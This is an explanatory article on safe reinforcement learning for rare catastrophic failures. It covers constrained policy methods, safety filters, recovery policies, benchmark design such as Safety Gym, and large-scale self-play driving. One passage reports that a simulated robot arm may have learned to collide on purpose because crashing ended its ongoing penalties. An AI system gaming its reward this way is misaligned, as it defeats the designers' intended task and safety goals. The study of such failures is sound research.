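Extreme value theory offers a way to learn about outcomes that are missing from the data. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) reports that methods using only the observed tail can do quite poorly when it contains few examples. The paper instead fits a curve to all losses above a moderate threshold $u$ and extends it to rarer, larger ones. For a loss $X$, the curve is the generalised Pareto distribution,

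$$P(X - u \le y \mid X > u) \approx 1 - \Big(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ determines how quickly large losses become rarer. The original algorithm had to re-estimate the objective separately for each policy parameter, which ruled out neural networks.

In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) removed that limit by differentiating through the fitted curve. They trained networks to hedge financial risk, which means making trades that offset possible losses. In normal markets, the networks behaved much like those trained on the observed tail, but they lost less in extreme scenarios, regardless of the number of training samples. When a statistical test rejects the curve, the method uses the observed tail instead.

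This works when moderate losses resemble smaller versions of extreme ones, as they often do in finance. At the hill crest the penalty is 0, 1 or 50,000, and no one could infer from penalties of 1, however many, that a penalty of 50,000 is possible. A reward that also reflected near misses might provide the intermediate losses. Pérez Mendoza and Godin also require the loss to change smoothly with the policy's parameters, but here the penalty jumps to 50,000 on contact.

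## Can an agent learn to avoid failures while causing few of them?

When a policy is trained on a real robot or a public road, engineers try to prevent as many failures as they can during training, but each failure they prevent leaves the policy with one fewer example to learn from.

Suppose a safety filter brakes the hill-crest car before the crest, whatever the policy proposes. Every approach then has a return of −1. At $q = 0.5$, a proposal to slow contributes −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 to the gradient estimate, and a proposal to keep speed contributes −1 × −0.5 = +0.5. The average is zero, so the policy never learns to slow, and without the filter the car would be as dangerous as before training.

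A small change to the reward fixes this. If the designer subtracts 1 whenever the filter overrides the policy, a proposal to keep speed earns a return of −2 and a proposal to slow earns −1. The gradient becomes +0.25, and about 500 of the 1,000 approaches in each batch include an override to learn from. The car learns to slow without any collisions. But it learns the filter's rule rather than how dangerous the crest is, and it would learn the same rule at a crest where no vehicle ever stops.

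### Constraints on the update

The mildest approach leaves the agent free to act and changes only how it learns. Lagrangian methods turn the constrained problem into a single objective,

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ the expected cost, $d$ the limit on that cost and $\lambda$ a penalty that changes during training. Each round has three steps:

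1. Run a batch of episodes and measure the reward and the cost.
2. Update the policy to increase the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the cost was above the limit, and lower it (but never below zero) if the cost was under the limit.

The designer has to supply a cost signal and a limit but doesn't have to know the right penalty. The learner finds the penalty by failing, so learning it is slow when failures are rare. With a limit of one collision in 100,000 approaches, $\lambda$ has to reach 10,000 before slowing is worthwhile. Even a car that never slows exceeds the limit by only 0.00009 collisions per approach. If $\lambda$ rises by that amount at each update, it needs about 110 million updates to reach 10,000.

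Steps a million times larger reduce this to about 110 updates on average, but $\lambda$ then moves erratically. It rises by 990 after a batch of 1,000 with one collision and falls by 10 after a batch with none. Once $\lambda$ passes 10,000, the car learns to slow down, collisions become rarer, and $\lambda$ drifts down until keeping speed is worthwhile again.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead looks for the best step that respects the limit at each update. It maximises the estimated gain in reward, subject to two conditions. The new policy must stay statistically close to the old one, and its predicted cost must satisfy

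$$J_C(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d,$$

where $A_C(s,a)$ is the extra cost of action $a$ compared with the old policy's average action. If the learner has seen no failures, it estimates both terms on the left as zero. The constraint then seems easy to satisfy, and CPO takes the same step as an unconstrained learner.

*SafeExplorer* tests CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on three simulated robots, with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. Both methods met the limit on a two-legged "cheetah", which fell an average of 17 times with CPO and 9 times with PPO-Lagrangian in 8 million steps. On a four-legged "ant" and a model of the Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, they exceeded it by up to 19 times. The Go1 fell about 37,000 times with CPO, compared with about 17,000 with plain PPO. Constrained updates can therefore fail to meet the limit even when there are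 plenty of falls to learn from.

### Giving rare unsafe actions more weight

In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) make constrained updates more pessimistic. Their method computes the usual gradient of the Lagrangian objective, then moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the objective most. It computes the gradient again there and applies this second gradient to the original parameters. They argue that limited data leave the right parameters uncertain, so the learner should improve a plausible but worse version of its policy.

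Mani and colleagues work out the effect for a single state and a policy that draws actions from a normal distribution. For an action $a$ standard deviations above the mean, with advantage $A$, the ordinary gradient is $Aa$. The pessimistic gradient is

$$A\,\Delta\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{a^2-\Delta^2}{2}\Big), \qquad \Delta = \begin{cases} a-\rho & \text{if } A<0,\\ a+\rho & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

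where $\rho$ sets the degree of pessimism. With $\rho = 0.1$, an action three standard deviations out counts for 30% more than usual if it turned out badly and 24% less if it turned out well. At one standard deviation, the weights barely change.

Mani and colleagues added this step to several constrained methods on four simulated tasks. It improved safety, return or both, and made episodes with very large safety violations less common. On one walking task, however, falls were still not rare, occurring in about 5% of episodes.

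"Rare" here also describes actions that the policy seldom chooses, not hazards that seldom appear. At the crest, a car collides because it takes an ordinary action, keeping its speed, when a rare hazard is present. In a batch without collisions, the nearby policy that looks worst is one that slows more often, and the gradient computed at that policy still favours keeping speed.

### Checking actions with a safety critic

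Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a safety critic to block dangerous actions. The critic learns from stored experience to estimate the probability that an action leads to failure, and the only prior knowledge it needs is a signal that indicates whether a failure has occurred. An extra term in its training raises the estimate for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the stored experience, so the critic rates unfamiliar actions as more dangerous than the evidence justifies.

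At each step, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and looks for those whose estimated danger is below

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(d - \hat f),$$

where $\hat f$ is the failure rate in the previous batch. If no candidate passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate. The policy update is also constrained and uses the same exaggerated estimates of danger.

The threshold is loosest after a batch without failures, and when failures are rare, nearly every batch has none. The threshold also requires great precision. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 3%, $\epsilon$ is at most 0.0003. With a limit of one in 100,000, $\epsilon$ is at most one in 10 million, far below a neural network's likely error.

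The extra term gives little protection at the crest either, because the stored data include both actions. If those data come from a policy like the current one, the upward and downward adjustments cancel. A critic trained on data without collisions then rates both actions as safe.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, and the average failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes. The limit was 3% in the main comparison, hundreds of times higher than the failure rate at the crest. Their walking robot started with a controller that could already keep it standing, because learning to walk from scratch was too difficult.

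### Handing control to a recovery policy

*SafeExplorer* relies on a separate recovery policy that can already keep a robot upright. The designer defines a safe region by the robot's height and tilt. Whenever the robot leaves this region, the recovery policy takes over until the robot returns or falls. Interventions are far more common than falls would be without the recovery policy, but the data from each one comes from the recovery policy rather than the policy being trained.

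*SafeExplorer* shows that the policy gradient is biased if the update treats this data as the learner's own. For the car with the braking filter, if the update attributes the filter's action to the policy, every approach counts as a decision to slow that returned −1. At $q = 0.5$, each approach contributes −0.5 to the gradient estimate, so the car learns to slow less, although the true gradient is zero.

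Importance sampling can't correct this when the recovery policy always takes the same action in a given state, because there is no probability density to divide by. Even with a random recovery policy, the weights can be extreme, and *SafeExplorer* found that they increased the variance by up to 13 orders of magnitude.

The correction follows from the policy-gradient derivation. The recovery policy's probabilities don't depend on $\theta$, so they vanish on differentiation, just as the physics does. That leaves

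$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G\sum_t \mathbb{I}_R(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{I}_R(s_t)$ is 1 inside the safe region and 0 outside it. The full return still counts, including what happened during recovery, but the learner adjusts only its own actions.

This gradient improves the combined system, not the policy alone. *SafeExplorer* bounds the difference between the two, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the bound is informative only if the policy, acting alone, would spend less than 1% of its discounted time outside the region. The bound also doesn't limit falls.

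The corrected gradient doesn't teach the policy what to do outside the safe region, so *SafeExplorer* adds two other training signals. First, the critic learns the actual outcome of each recovery. The robot earns no reward while recovering, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a successful recovery that takes 50 steps cuts the value of the state where it began to about 60% of the value at re-entry. This creates an incentive to avoid near misses as well as falls. Second, the policy learns to imitate the actions used in successful recoveries only. The safe region expands during training, so the policy gradually handles more difficult states.

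| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including the recovery policy's own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The last column is the fairer measure for anyone who must train a recovery policy from scratch, though several later training runs could reuse the same policy. The benefit also depends on how good that policy is. On a two-legged walking task, poor recovery controllers caused about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the robot from learning the task.

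The ant's recovery policy was mediocre, and 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall. *SafeExplorer* still reached the target reward in all ten runs, while none of the five main comparison methods reached it in any run. Imitating only successful recoveries accounted for most of the difference. With the recovery policy switched off after training, the ant fell 90 times in the evaluation, compared with 939 for an ant trained by PPO. The Go1 continued to rely on its recovery policy.

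On its own, the gradient correction did not help, and it gave the lowest reward of any variant on the cheetah. A version without the correction earned at least as much reward as the full method on the cheetah and the Go1, but had 3 to 11 times as many falls across the three robots.

### Does a permanent filter reduce performance?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a safety filter need not reduce performance if it is permissive enough and stays in place after training. The paper's "perfect" filter uses the largest set of states from which a controller can stay safe forever. It allows any action that is certain to keep the system in that set and replaces all others.

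Such a filter replaces every unsafe action, so no policy can fail with it in place. Because the filter leaves safe actions alone, a policy that never fails behaves the same with or without it. The best return with the filter therefore equals the best return of any policy that never fails. The learner can treat the filter as part of the environment, so an algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary decision problems of this kind also converges with the filter.

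The theorem compares the filtered policy only with policies that never fail. At the crest, keeping speed always carries some risk, so a perfect filter slows the car every time. The theorem wouldn't count the lost time as a loss of performance, even if the collision penalty were low enough to make keeping speed the better choice. The theorem also requires some states from which the system can stay safe with certainty, and in traffic there may be none.

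Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In one task the car drove to a goal past four pillars, and in the other it circled as fast as it could inside a square wall. Both filters used a fallback policy trained by reinforcement learning. The first used a learned critic to check whether the situation was safe. The second simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated car reached a known safe state, such as a complete stop.

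The simulation-based filter had no violations in five runs of each task. The critic-based filter had some because its estimates were imperfect, but it had fewer than CPO or unfiltered soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. Both filtered versions matched or beat the final returns of these baselines. On the circling task, the simulation-based filter also sped up learning, probably because the car wasted less time on actions that led into the wall.

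These results support the theorem, but zero violations required a simulator that could predict the car's future and a car that was always safe when stopped. Neither condition holds on a motorway. The count also covers only the training of the task policy, after the fallback policy and critic had learned in simulation.

*FAITH* (2026) aims to extend filters to more complex robots. It trains the critic, a backup policy and the filter together, while PPO trains the task policy with no safety term in its reward. During training, the agent also runs the backup policy on some trajectories, so that the critic isn't applied to states absent from its training data. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee for an ideal filter doesn't cover the learned one.

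A policy trained with a filter can come to depend on it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) designs for this dependence. Its robots learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides, and it says that using the same filter in training and deployment is critical. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained with only the filter performed well across more than 1,000 random test environments while the filter was active, but much worse without it. A policy trained with both the filter and a safety reward could still reach its goal without the filter. The hill-crest car behaves the same way when overrides are penalized.

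### When interventions stall learning

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that abrupt interventions can prevent a policy from learning at all. Once a safety filter takes over, different unsafe proposed actions lead to the same result, so the critic can't learn which was better. The sudden switch between controllers also makes values harder to estimate near the boundary.

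The demonstration used a cart that balances a pole. The backup controller steered the cart towards the centre of its track, while the task was to hold it at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the centre. With a filter that switched abruptly, interventions became less frequent at first, but for the two off-centre targets the decline stopped after about 20,000 steps, the critic's error rose sharply, and learning stalled.

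Cao and colleagues' method, AutoSafe, blends the two controllers:

$$\tilde a = (1-\lambda)\,a_\theta + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^{p}-1}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a blending weight, not a penalty, and $m$ is the safety margin, which falls from 1 well inside the safe region to 0 at its edge. The learner adjusts $p$, which sets how late the backup controller steps in. Halfway to the edge, the backup gets a weight of 27% if $p = 2$ and less than 1% if $p = 10$. At the edge, it takes over completely. Blending also reduces random exploration near danger. Equal weights, for example, halve the standard deviation of the policy's random variation.

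| Return (violations), average of five runs | Cart and pole | Insulin dosing | Drone | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no safety mechanism | 479 (74) | −155 (24) | 1 (2,437) | 602 (1,896) |
| Lagrangian | 475 (99) | −193 (24) | 0 (262,756) | 18 (17,825) |
| Abrupt filter | 385 (0) | −124 (0) | 18 (50) | 1,881 (0.2) |
| AutoSafe | 478 (0) | −131 (0) | 741 (0) | 2,015 (0) |

AutoSafe's clearest advantage was on the drone. The abrupt filter did slightly better at insulin dosing, and on the four-legged robot the difference in return was small compared with the variation between runs. The Lagrangian method had more violations than plain SAC on three of the four tasks. AutoSafe also safely trained a policy on a real cart and pole in three runs.

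AutoSafe's safety comes largely from its backup controller, which engineers have to design from a model of the system before training begins. AutoSafe therefore doesn't need to learn from failures to keep the system safe, but it can't discover a hazard that the model omits.

Oh and colleagues' theorem is consistent with these results because it concerns the best policy achievable in the long run. Its convergence result covers only algorithms already guaranteed to converge, which deep reinforcement learning algorithms usually aren't. The filters also differ, since Cao and colleagues' abrupt filter takes over inside a safety margin and can pull the cart away from its target, while Oh and colleagues aimed for the most permissive filter they could learn.

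Projection filters, which replace an unsafe action with a nearby safe one, raise a related theoretical problem. Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, argue that projection undermines any convergence guarantee of the underlying algorithm. They instead let the policy draw only from the set of safe actions $C(s)$, with probabilities

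$$\pi^C_\theta(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(C(s)\mid s)}.$$

They prove that a policy gradient for this restricted policy converges under suitable conditions. But the designer must know which actions are safe in every state. At the crest, slowing is the only safe action, so the restricted policy slows whatever its parameters are, and the gradient is again zero.

### Letting the failures happen elsewhere

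If a simulator is available, the safety mechanism can learn from failures there before the agent starts its real task. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, did this for a simulated small drone and a simulated cart with a pole. They first trained a safety policy from a wide variety of starting states. Its critics learned to predict how long the policy would take to reach a stable position and how close it would come to failure on the way. A second policy then learned to reach chosen goals, and the safety policy took over whenever the average of the worst 10% of predictions indicated too much risk.

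The worst cart run had 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps, and the worst drone run had 7 in a million. Some runs had none. The cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a learner without protection, partly because some goals were close to the edge of the track. Stricter thresholds eliminated mistakes in every cart run but left many more goals out of reach.

The number of mistakes depended mainly on the first stage. One safety policy for the cart led to no mistakes in three runs, while another led to more than 25 in its worst run. Under the main settings, all the cart's mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken over, so it had taken over too late. In a typical case, the critics' estimates disagreed strongly just before the failure, which suggests that the critics had been trained on few similar situations. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest treating such disagreement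 as a warning and continuing to train the safety policy during the second stage.

Filters therefore also lack data on rare events, because ordinary driving or walking rarely reaches the states where they matter most. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter for assisted racing, trained in a simulator that restarts each car at a standstill, so the training program first brings the car up to speed and then pushes it into danger with random and adversarial manoeuvres. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts training episodes near states where the filter has failed but could still have recovered. It favours states with high task rewards, because an overcautious filter would do the most harm there.

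Without a faithful simulator, the learner needs some other knowledge of how the system behaves. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from an approximate model with a known limit on its error and assumes that at least one policy is safe under every model within that limit. The algorithm samples several plausible models and accepts only policies whose expected cost stays within bounds in all of them. As data accumulate, the models become more alike and the agent can act less cautiously. At the hill crest, at least one of the sampled models would have to include the stopped vehicle. Otherwise, until its first collision, the agent would judge it safe to keep its speed.

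## Do the standard simulated benchmarks test rare failures?

Researchers usually compare safe-learning methods on shared sets of simulated tasks. One of the best known is Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019. The announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. But in the benchmark's tasks, unsafe events are so common that a robot can pass while acting unsafely for 25 steps of every episode.

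### How Safety Gym works

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe 18 environments that combine three robots, three tasks and two levels of danger. The robots are Point, which moves on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. The tasks are to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of places. Depending on the task, the robot must stay out of marked circles on the floor and avoid touching fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons or moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot can't memorise one safe route.

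At each step, the environment gives a reward for the task and a separate cost, which is 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an unsafe contact doesn't end it. Brushing against a vase for one step adds the same cost as driving into a pillar for one step.

Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode, or 2.5% of steps. The software doesn't fix this limit, but later researchers have kept it. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting three measures: the final policy's return, its cost per episode, and the average cost per step over all of training.

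*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, adds two robots, new tasks such as running under a speed limit, camera-only versions and a pair of robotic hands. Ji and colleagues criticise the original cost signal for ignoring severity. They argue that knocking a vase hard should receive a higher cost than nudging it, and that recording several simultaneous violations as a single 1 discards information.

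### How often do the robots do something unsafe?

Ray and colleagues show the cost of untrained agents only as the starting points of learning curves, so the clearest baseline is an agent trained with PPO for reward alone. Ji and colleagues tested such agents alongside constrained ones.

| Return (cost per episode) | PPO, reward alone | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reaching goals | 26.3 (48) | 12.5 (38) | 20.5 (27) |
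| Car, pressing buttons | 15.7 (399) | 0.1 (12) | 1.3 (44) |
| Doggo, reaching goals | 43.1 (57) | 2.0 (0) | 12.7 (12) |
| Humanoid, running under a speed limit | 9,118 (960) | 6,587 (19) | 6,486 (0.2) |

If these episodes also last 1,000 steps, the agents trained for reward alone did something unsafe on about 5% of steps for Point, 40% for Car, and 96% for the humanoid.

An agent counts as successful if its cost is 25 or less. Because no episode can have a cost above 1,000, an agent exactly at the limit must do something unsafe in at least 2.5% of its episodes, which is 250 times as often as one in 10,000. An agent that did something unsafe for a single step in one episode out of 10,000 would have an expected cost of 0.0001, or 1/250,000 of the limit.

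Some agents do score far below 25. Doggo had no violations with PPO-Lagrangian, but it also earned less than 5% of what it earned with plain PPO. With CPO, the humanoid almost stopped speeding and kept about 70% of the return. But Ji and colleagues evaluated each method over only ten iterations with several random seeds. Even if an agent completed 30 episodes without a violation, its true violation rate could still be nearly one episode in ten, at 95% confidence.

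The learners also have far more violations to learn from than the hill-crest car does. For Point and Car, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30 episodes, so an agent at the limit takes 750 unsafe steps per batch. When trained for reward alone, Point exceeds the limit by about 23 unsafe steps per episode. A hill-crest car that never slows exceeds its own limit by 0.00009, so Point's excess is roughly 260,000 times larger. A Lagrangian method that adjusts its penalty quickly on these benchmarks could therefore adjust it far too slowly at the crest.

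Every environment that counts towards the benchmark contains dangers in every layout, so the benchmark has no equivalent of the stopped vehicle that appears once in 10,000 approaches. Failures could still become rare if an agent got so good at avoiding dangers that it failed only in unusual layouts, for example when a gremlin cuts off its way out between two pillars. But a constrained learner has no incentive to become that good when the limit is 25, and a few dozen test episodes would probably be too few to show whether it had.

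### Why the designers made danger common

Ray and colleagues wanted instead to measure how much harm an agent does while it learns. They expected that human behaviour and other real-world complexities would be hard to simulate, and that researchers would start training directly in the real world. Their third measure, the average cost over training, counts every unsafe step, including those within the limit.

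They also wanted reward and safety to conflict. If agents became safe just by learning the task, the benchmark couldn't distinguish a safe-learning method from an ordinary one. They tested unconstrained PPO partly to confirm that it earned high returns by taking unsafe actions. The two levels of danger let researchers try an idea on easier tasks first.

Common dangers also take less training to study. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, with three random seeds for each method and environment. A hazard that appeared in one episode in 10,000 would occur once per training run on average, and 37% of runs would never include it.

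These are good reasons for a benchmark of safe exploration, and Ray and colleagues don't present it as a test of rare failures. They point out that standard methods without a store of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them", and suggest methods with memory or a model of the environment. Problems arise when researchers treat a good score as general evidence of safety. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark comparisons use only the final policy's return and cost, which leaves out even the harm done during training.

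Oh and colleagues object to limiting expected cost, because such a limit can permit rare but catastrophic failures. But even their own tests, which aimed for zero violations, had obstacles in every episode.

### Does the ranking of methods carry over?

On Safety Gym, Lagrangian methods kept to the cost limit much better than CPO. Averaged over the 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian's excess cost was 3% of plain PPO's, while CPO's was 59%. But PPO-Lagrangian's return was much lower, at 24% of plain PPO's compared with 78% for CPO.

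A more recent comparison gives the opposite ranking for safety. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) trained two simulated robots, one that could move in any direction and one that had to steer, to cross a map with five obstacles. They measured the share of policies during training that met the safety limit, averaged over five runs. Their method, RL-SGF, chooses each update so that the next policy should also meet the limit. They compared it with a primal-dual method, which is a Lagrangian method, using two starting values for the penalty.

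| Share of policies within the limit | Primal-dual, penalty starts at 0 | Primal-dual, penalty starts at 4 | CPO | RL-SGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that moves freely | 27% | 85% | 99.88% | 99.96% |
| Robot that steers | 2% | 83% | 99.72% | 99.83% |

CPO and RL-SGF differ only slightly from each other but greatly from the primal-dual method. For the first robot, about nine policies out of 7,500 were unsafe with CPO and about three with RL-SGF. RL-SGF's clearer advantage over CPO was a higher return on the steering robot.

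The rankings may disagree because the two comparisons used different tasks and policies, or because Safety Gym's excess costs describe policies at the end of training, while these percentages cover all of training. The starting penalty could also be a reason, since it strongly affected the primal-dual method's results. Neither comparison gives much reason to expect the same ranking when failures are rare.

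"Safe" is also a weak label here. It means that the estimated expected cost was within the limit, and the cost gives credit for time spent away from obstacles, which can offset time spent inside one. For episodes of $T$ steps, ignoring discounting, Mestres and colleagues state that a policy within the limit avoids collisions with probability greater than

$$1 - \beta T,$$

where $\beta$ is a setting in the cost. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, as for the first robot, this guarantees only that more than half of episodes are free of collisions. With $\beta = 0.05$, as for the second, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. The actual collision rates may have been much lower. But the estimates for the first robot came from 100 episodes per update, and 99% of such batches would contain no failure with a probability of one in 10,000.

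### Rewarding distance from danger

Another way to help a learner is to add a warning to the reward before each collision. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested this with PPO on a simulated robot arm that had to reach goals past two pillars. The policy couldn't observe the pillars, but they stood in nearly the same places in every episode, so it could learn their positions from the reward.

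The basic reward subtracted 0.2 for each step inside a pillar and 0.05 for every step taken. It therefore didn't distinguish between passing a pillar at one millimetre and at ten centimetres, and the penalty for time favoured the shorter path. Hao added a penalty for being close to each pillar,

$$1.5\left(\frac{8-d}{8}\right)^2 \quad \text{when } d < 8,$$

where $d$ is the horizontal distance to the pillar's surface in centimetres, or zero inside the pillar. At four centimetres the penalty is 0.375 per step, already more than the basic penalty for a collision.

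| 30 training runs per group | With the distance penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached and kept zero measured collisions | 30 | 21 |
| Median training steps needed | 15,000 | 127,500 |
| Goals reached at the end of training | 93.5% | 99.0% |
| Average closest distance to a pillar | 48 mm | 10 mm |
| Collisions after training, original pillars | 0% | 6.5% |
| Collisions after training, pillars 83% wider | 5.3% | 90.4% |

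The arm kept a wider margin, but it reached fewer goals and its path was about 19% longer. Most of the goals it missed were at the far edge of the area, and Hao didn't establish why. The margin is a fixed distance learned in training, so it protects the arm from wider pillars only if the extra width fits within it.

Raising the collision penalty without adding a distance penalty worked much less well. When the pillars were widest, only one of ten runs with a collision penalty 25 times larger still reached at least half the goals safely, and only two of ten did with a penalty 50 times larger. All 30 runs with the distance penalty did. Hao didn't compare the distance penalty with CPO or Lagrangian methods, so there may be better ways to get this margin.

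Collisions in this task didn't end the episode, because the arm could pass through the pillars. In preliminary runs where collisions did end it, the policy without the distance penalty ended up colliding in every training episode. It may have learned to crash because crashing stopped the ongoing penalties, as with Pham and colleagues' arm.

"Zero measured collisions" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Hao tested each policy on 20 goals at each checkpoint during training, so the lowest nonzero collision rate a test could record was 5%. A policy that collides in 1% of episodes would pass such a test 82% of the time, and one that collides in 5% would pass 36% of the time. At 95% confidence, 20 episodes without a collision rule out only collision probabilities above about 14%. The final tests of all 30 runs total 600 episodes, which could rule out an average rate above one in 200 if the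 episodes were independent. The tests can't distinguish a policy that never collides from one that collides once in 10,000 episodes.

The distance penalty would also do little for a rare hazard. Every direct path to a goal crossed at least one pillar, so the arm got plenty of practice. At the hill crest, a penalty for approaching the stopped vehicle would apply in only one episode in 10,000, because the vehicle appears only that often. The penalty could help a learner that already encounters a danger often and needs to reduce its remaining failures.

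### What a benchmark for rare failures would need

The hazard's frequency is the most important thing to vary. A benchmark could include the same hazard in every episode, then in one episode in 100, then in one in 10,000, while keeping it equally hard to avoid. Ecoffet and colleagues varied the frequency of willing partners in a similar way, but went no lower than one in ten. Safety Gym lets users build new environments, so a designer could start from its existing robots and tasks. The rules would also have to state whether a method may make the hazard more frequent during training, because otherwise methods that use importance sampling would compete with methods that have to wait for the hazard to appear.

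Failures should also vary in severity, and some should end the episode or damage the robot. Some hazards should give no warning, so that a reward for keeping distance can't solve every task. The tests should include conditions absent from training, such as Hao's wider pillars. The *safe-control-gym* benchmark (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) can disturb a robot's controls, measurements or inertial properties, and can repeat the same disturbances. A designer could use it to give every method the same rare shock at the same moment.

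If the designer sets the hazard's frequency, testing does not have to take millions of episodes. Suppose a policy fails in 5% of 1,000 test episodes that all include the hazard. If the hazard normally appears in one episode in 10,000, it would cause a failure in about one episode in 200,000. Finding failures unrelated to the hazard would still require ordinary episodes.

Researchers should report the failure rate, the number of test episodes, the task success rate, how often the learner met the hazard in training, and how many failures occurred during training. They should also show each training run separately. In Hao's experiment without the distance penalty, 9 of the 30 runs never settled at zero measured collisions. A researcher who had trained only three runs, the number of seeds in the original Safety Gym experiments, would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no such run.

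## Does a very large amount of simulated driving make special methods unnecessary?

If a car already slows at a hill crest 99% of the time, training needs a batch of about 3 million approaches for a 95% chance that the gradient estimate has the right sign. Collecting that many on a real road would be infeasible, but Gigaflow, a driving simulator from researchers at Apple, runs about 1.2 million steps per second on eight graphics processors. At ten steps per approach, it would produce the whole batch in 25 seconds.

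The argument for scale is that, with enough simulated driving, an ordinary policy-gradient method should learn about rare collisions without importance sampling, tail-focused objectives or specially chosen near misses. Self-play would produce the dangerous situations. The other road users run copies of the policy in training, so they drive badly at first and better later, and they keep getting into situations that nobody had to script. Each of them also supplies training data.

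### 1.6 billion kilometres

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used the Gigaflow simulator to train one policy with PPO for 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. The run took under ten days and cost under $8,000, at less than $5 per million kilometres. Gigaflow simulated 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on variants of eight synthetic maps. Drivers earned rewards for reaching goals and received penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and several other faults. Gigaflow randomly set the weights on these rewards and penalties for each driver, so some drove cautiously and a few would drive against the traffic. No driver could see another driver's weights or goals.

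Some skills needed nearly all of this practice. Merging three streams of traffic without lights took the full 1.6 billion kilometres, whereas the cars learned to merge reliably past a blocked section of motorway after about 90 million.

The finished policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On nuPlan, which recreates recorded traffic, it scored 93.8 out of 100; the previous best was 92.2. In a long test among copies of itself, it drove more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents, which include collisions and leaving the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers.

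That comparison makes the policy look better than it is, because the long test was easier than training. Each world had 50 road users, no noise in how vehicles responded, and ordinary traffic lights instead of randomised ones. The drivers were all copies of the policy with settings that put safety first, and they made 15 decisions per second instead of about three.

The policy did much worse among other traffic. On Waymax, a benchmark that also recreates recorded scenes, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios of eight seconds each. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched all of them and blamed the policy for only five. In most of the others, a benchmark-controlled car made the collision unavoidable, or the scene began with a collision. The scenarios total 98 hours of driving, so the policy caused about one collision every 20 hours. Even those five had other contributing causes, such as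 perception errors, and crashes per year are hard to estimate from short scenes among scripted cars. Still, 17.5 years is nearly 8,000 times as long as 20 hours, and much of that gap must come from the difference in the surrounding traffic.

Very low failure rates also exposed bugs in the simulator. When a rare bug was present, it caused most of the remaining failures. For example, gaps of under a millimetre between pieces of the road map could make the simulator count a car as off the road. The team repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of their failures and fixed the bugs, which improved both training and benchmark results.

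### Is Gigaflow an ordinary policy gradient?

Gigaflow uses PPO, but it discards most of the data. Late in training, nearly all of the driving is orderly and the critic predicts its outcome well, so the advantages are close to zero. Gigaflow drops every step whose estimated advantage $\hat A$ satisfies

$$|\hat A| < 0.01\,\bar A_{\max},$$

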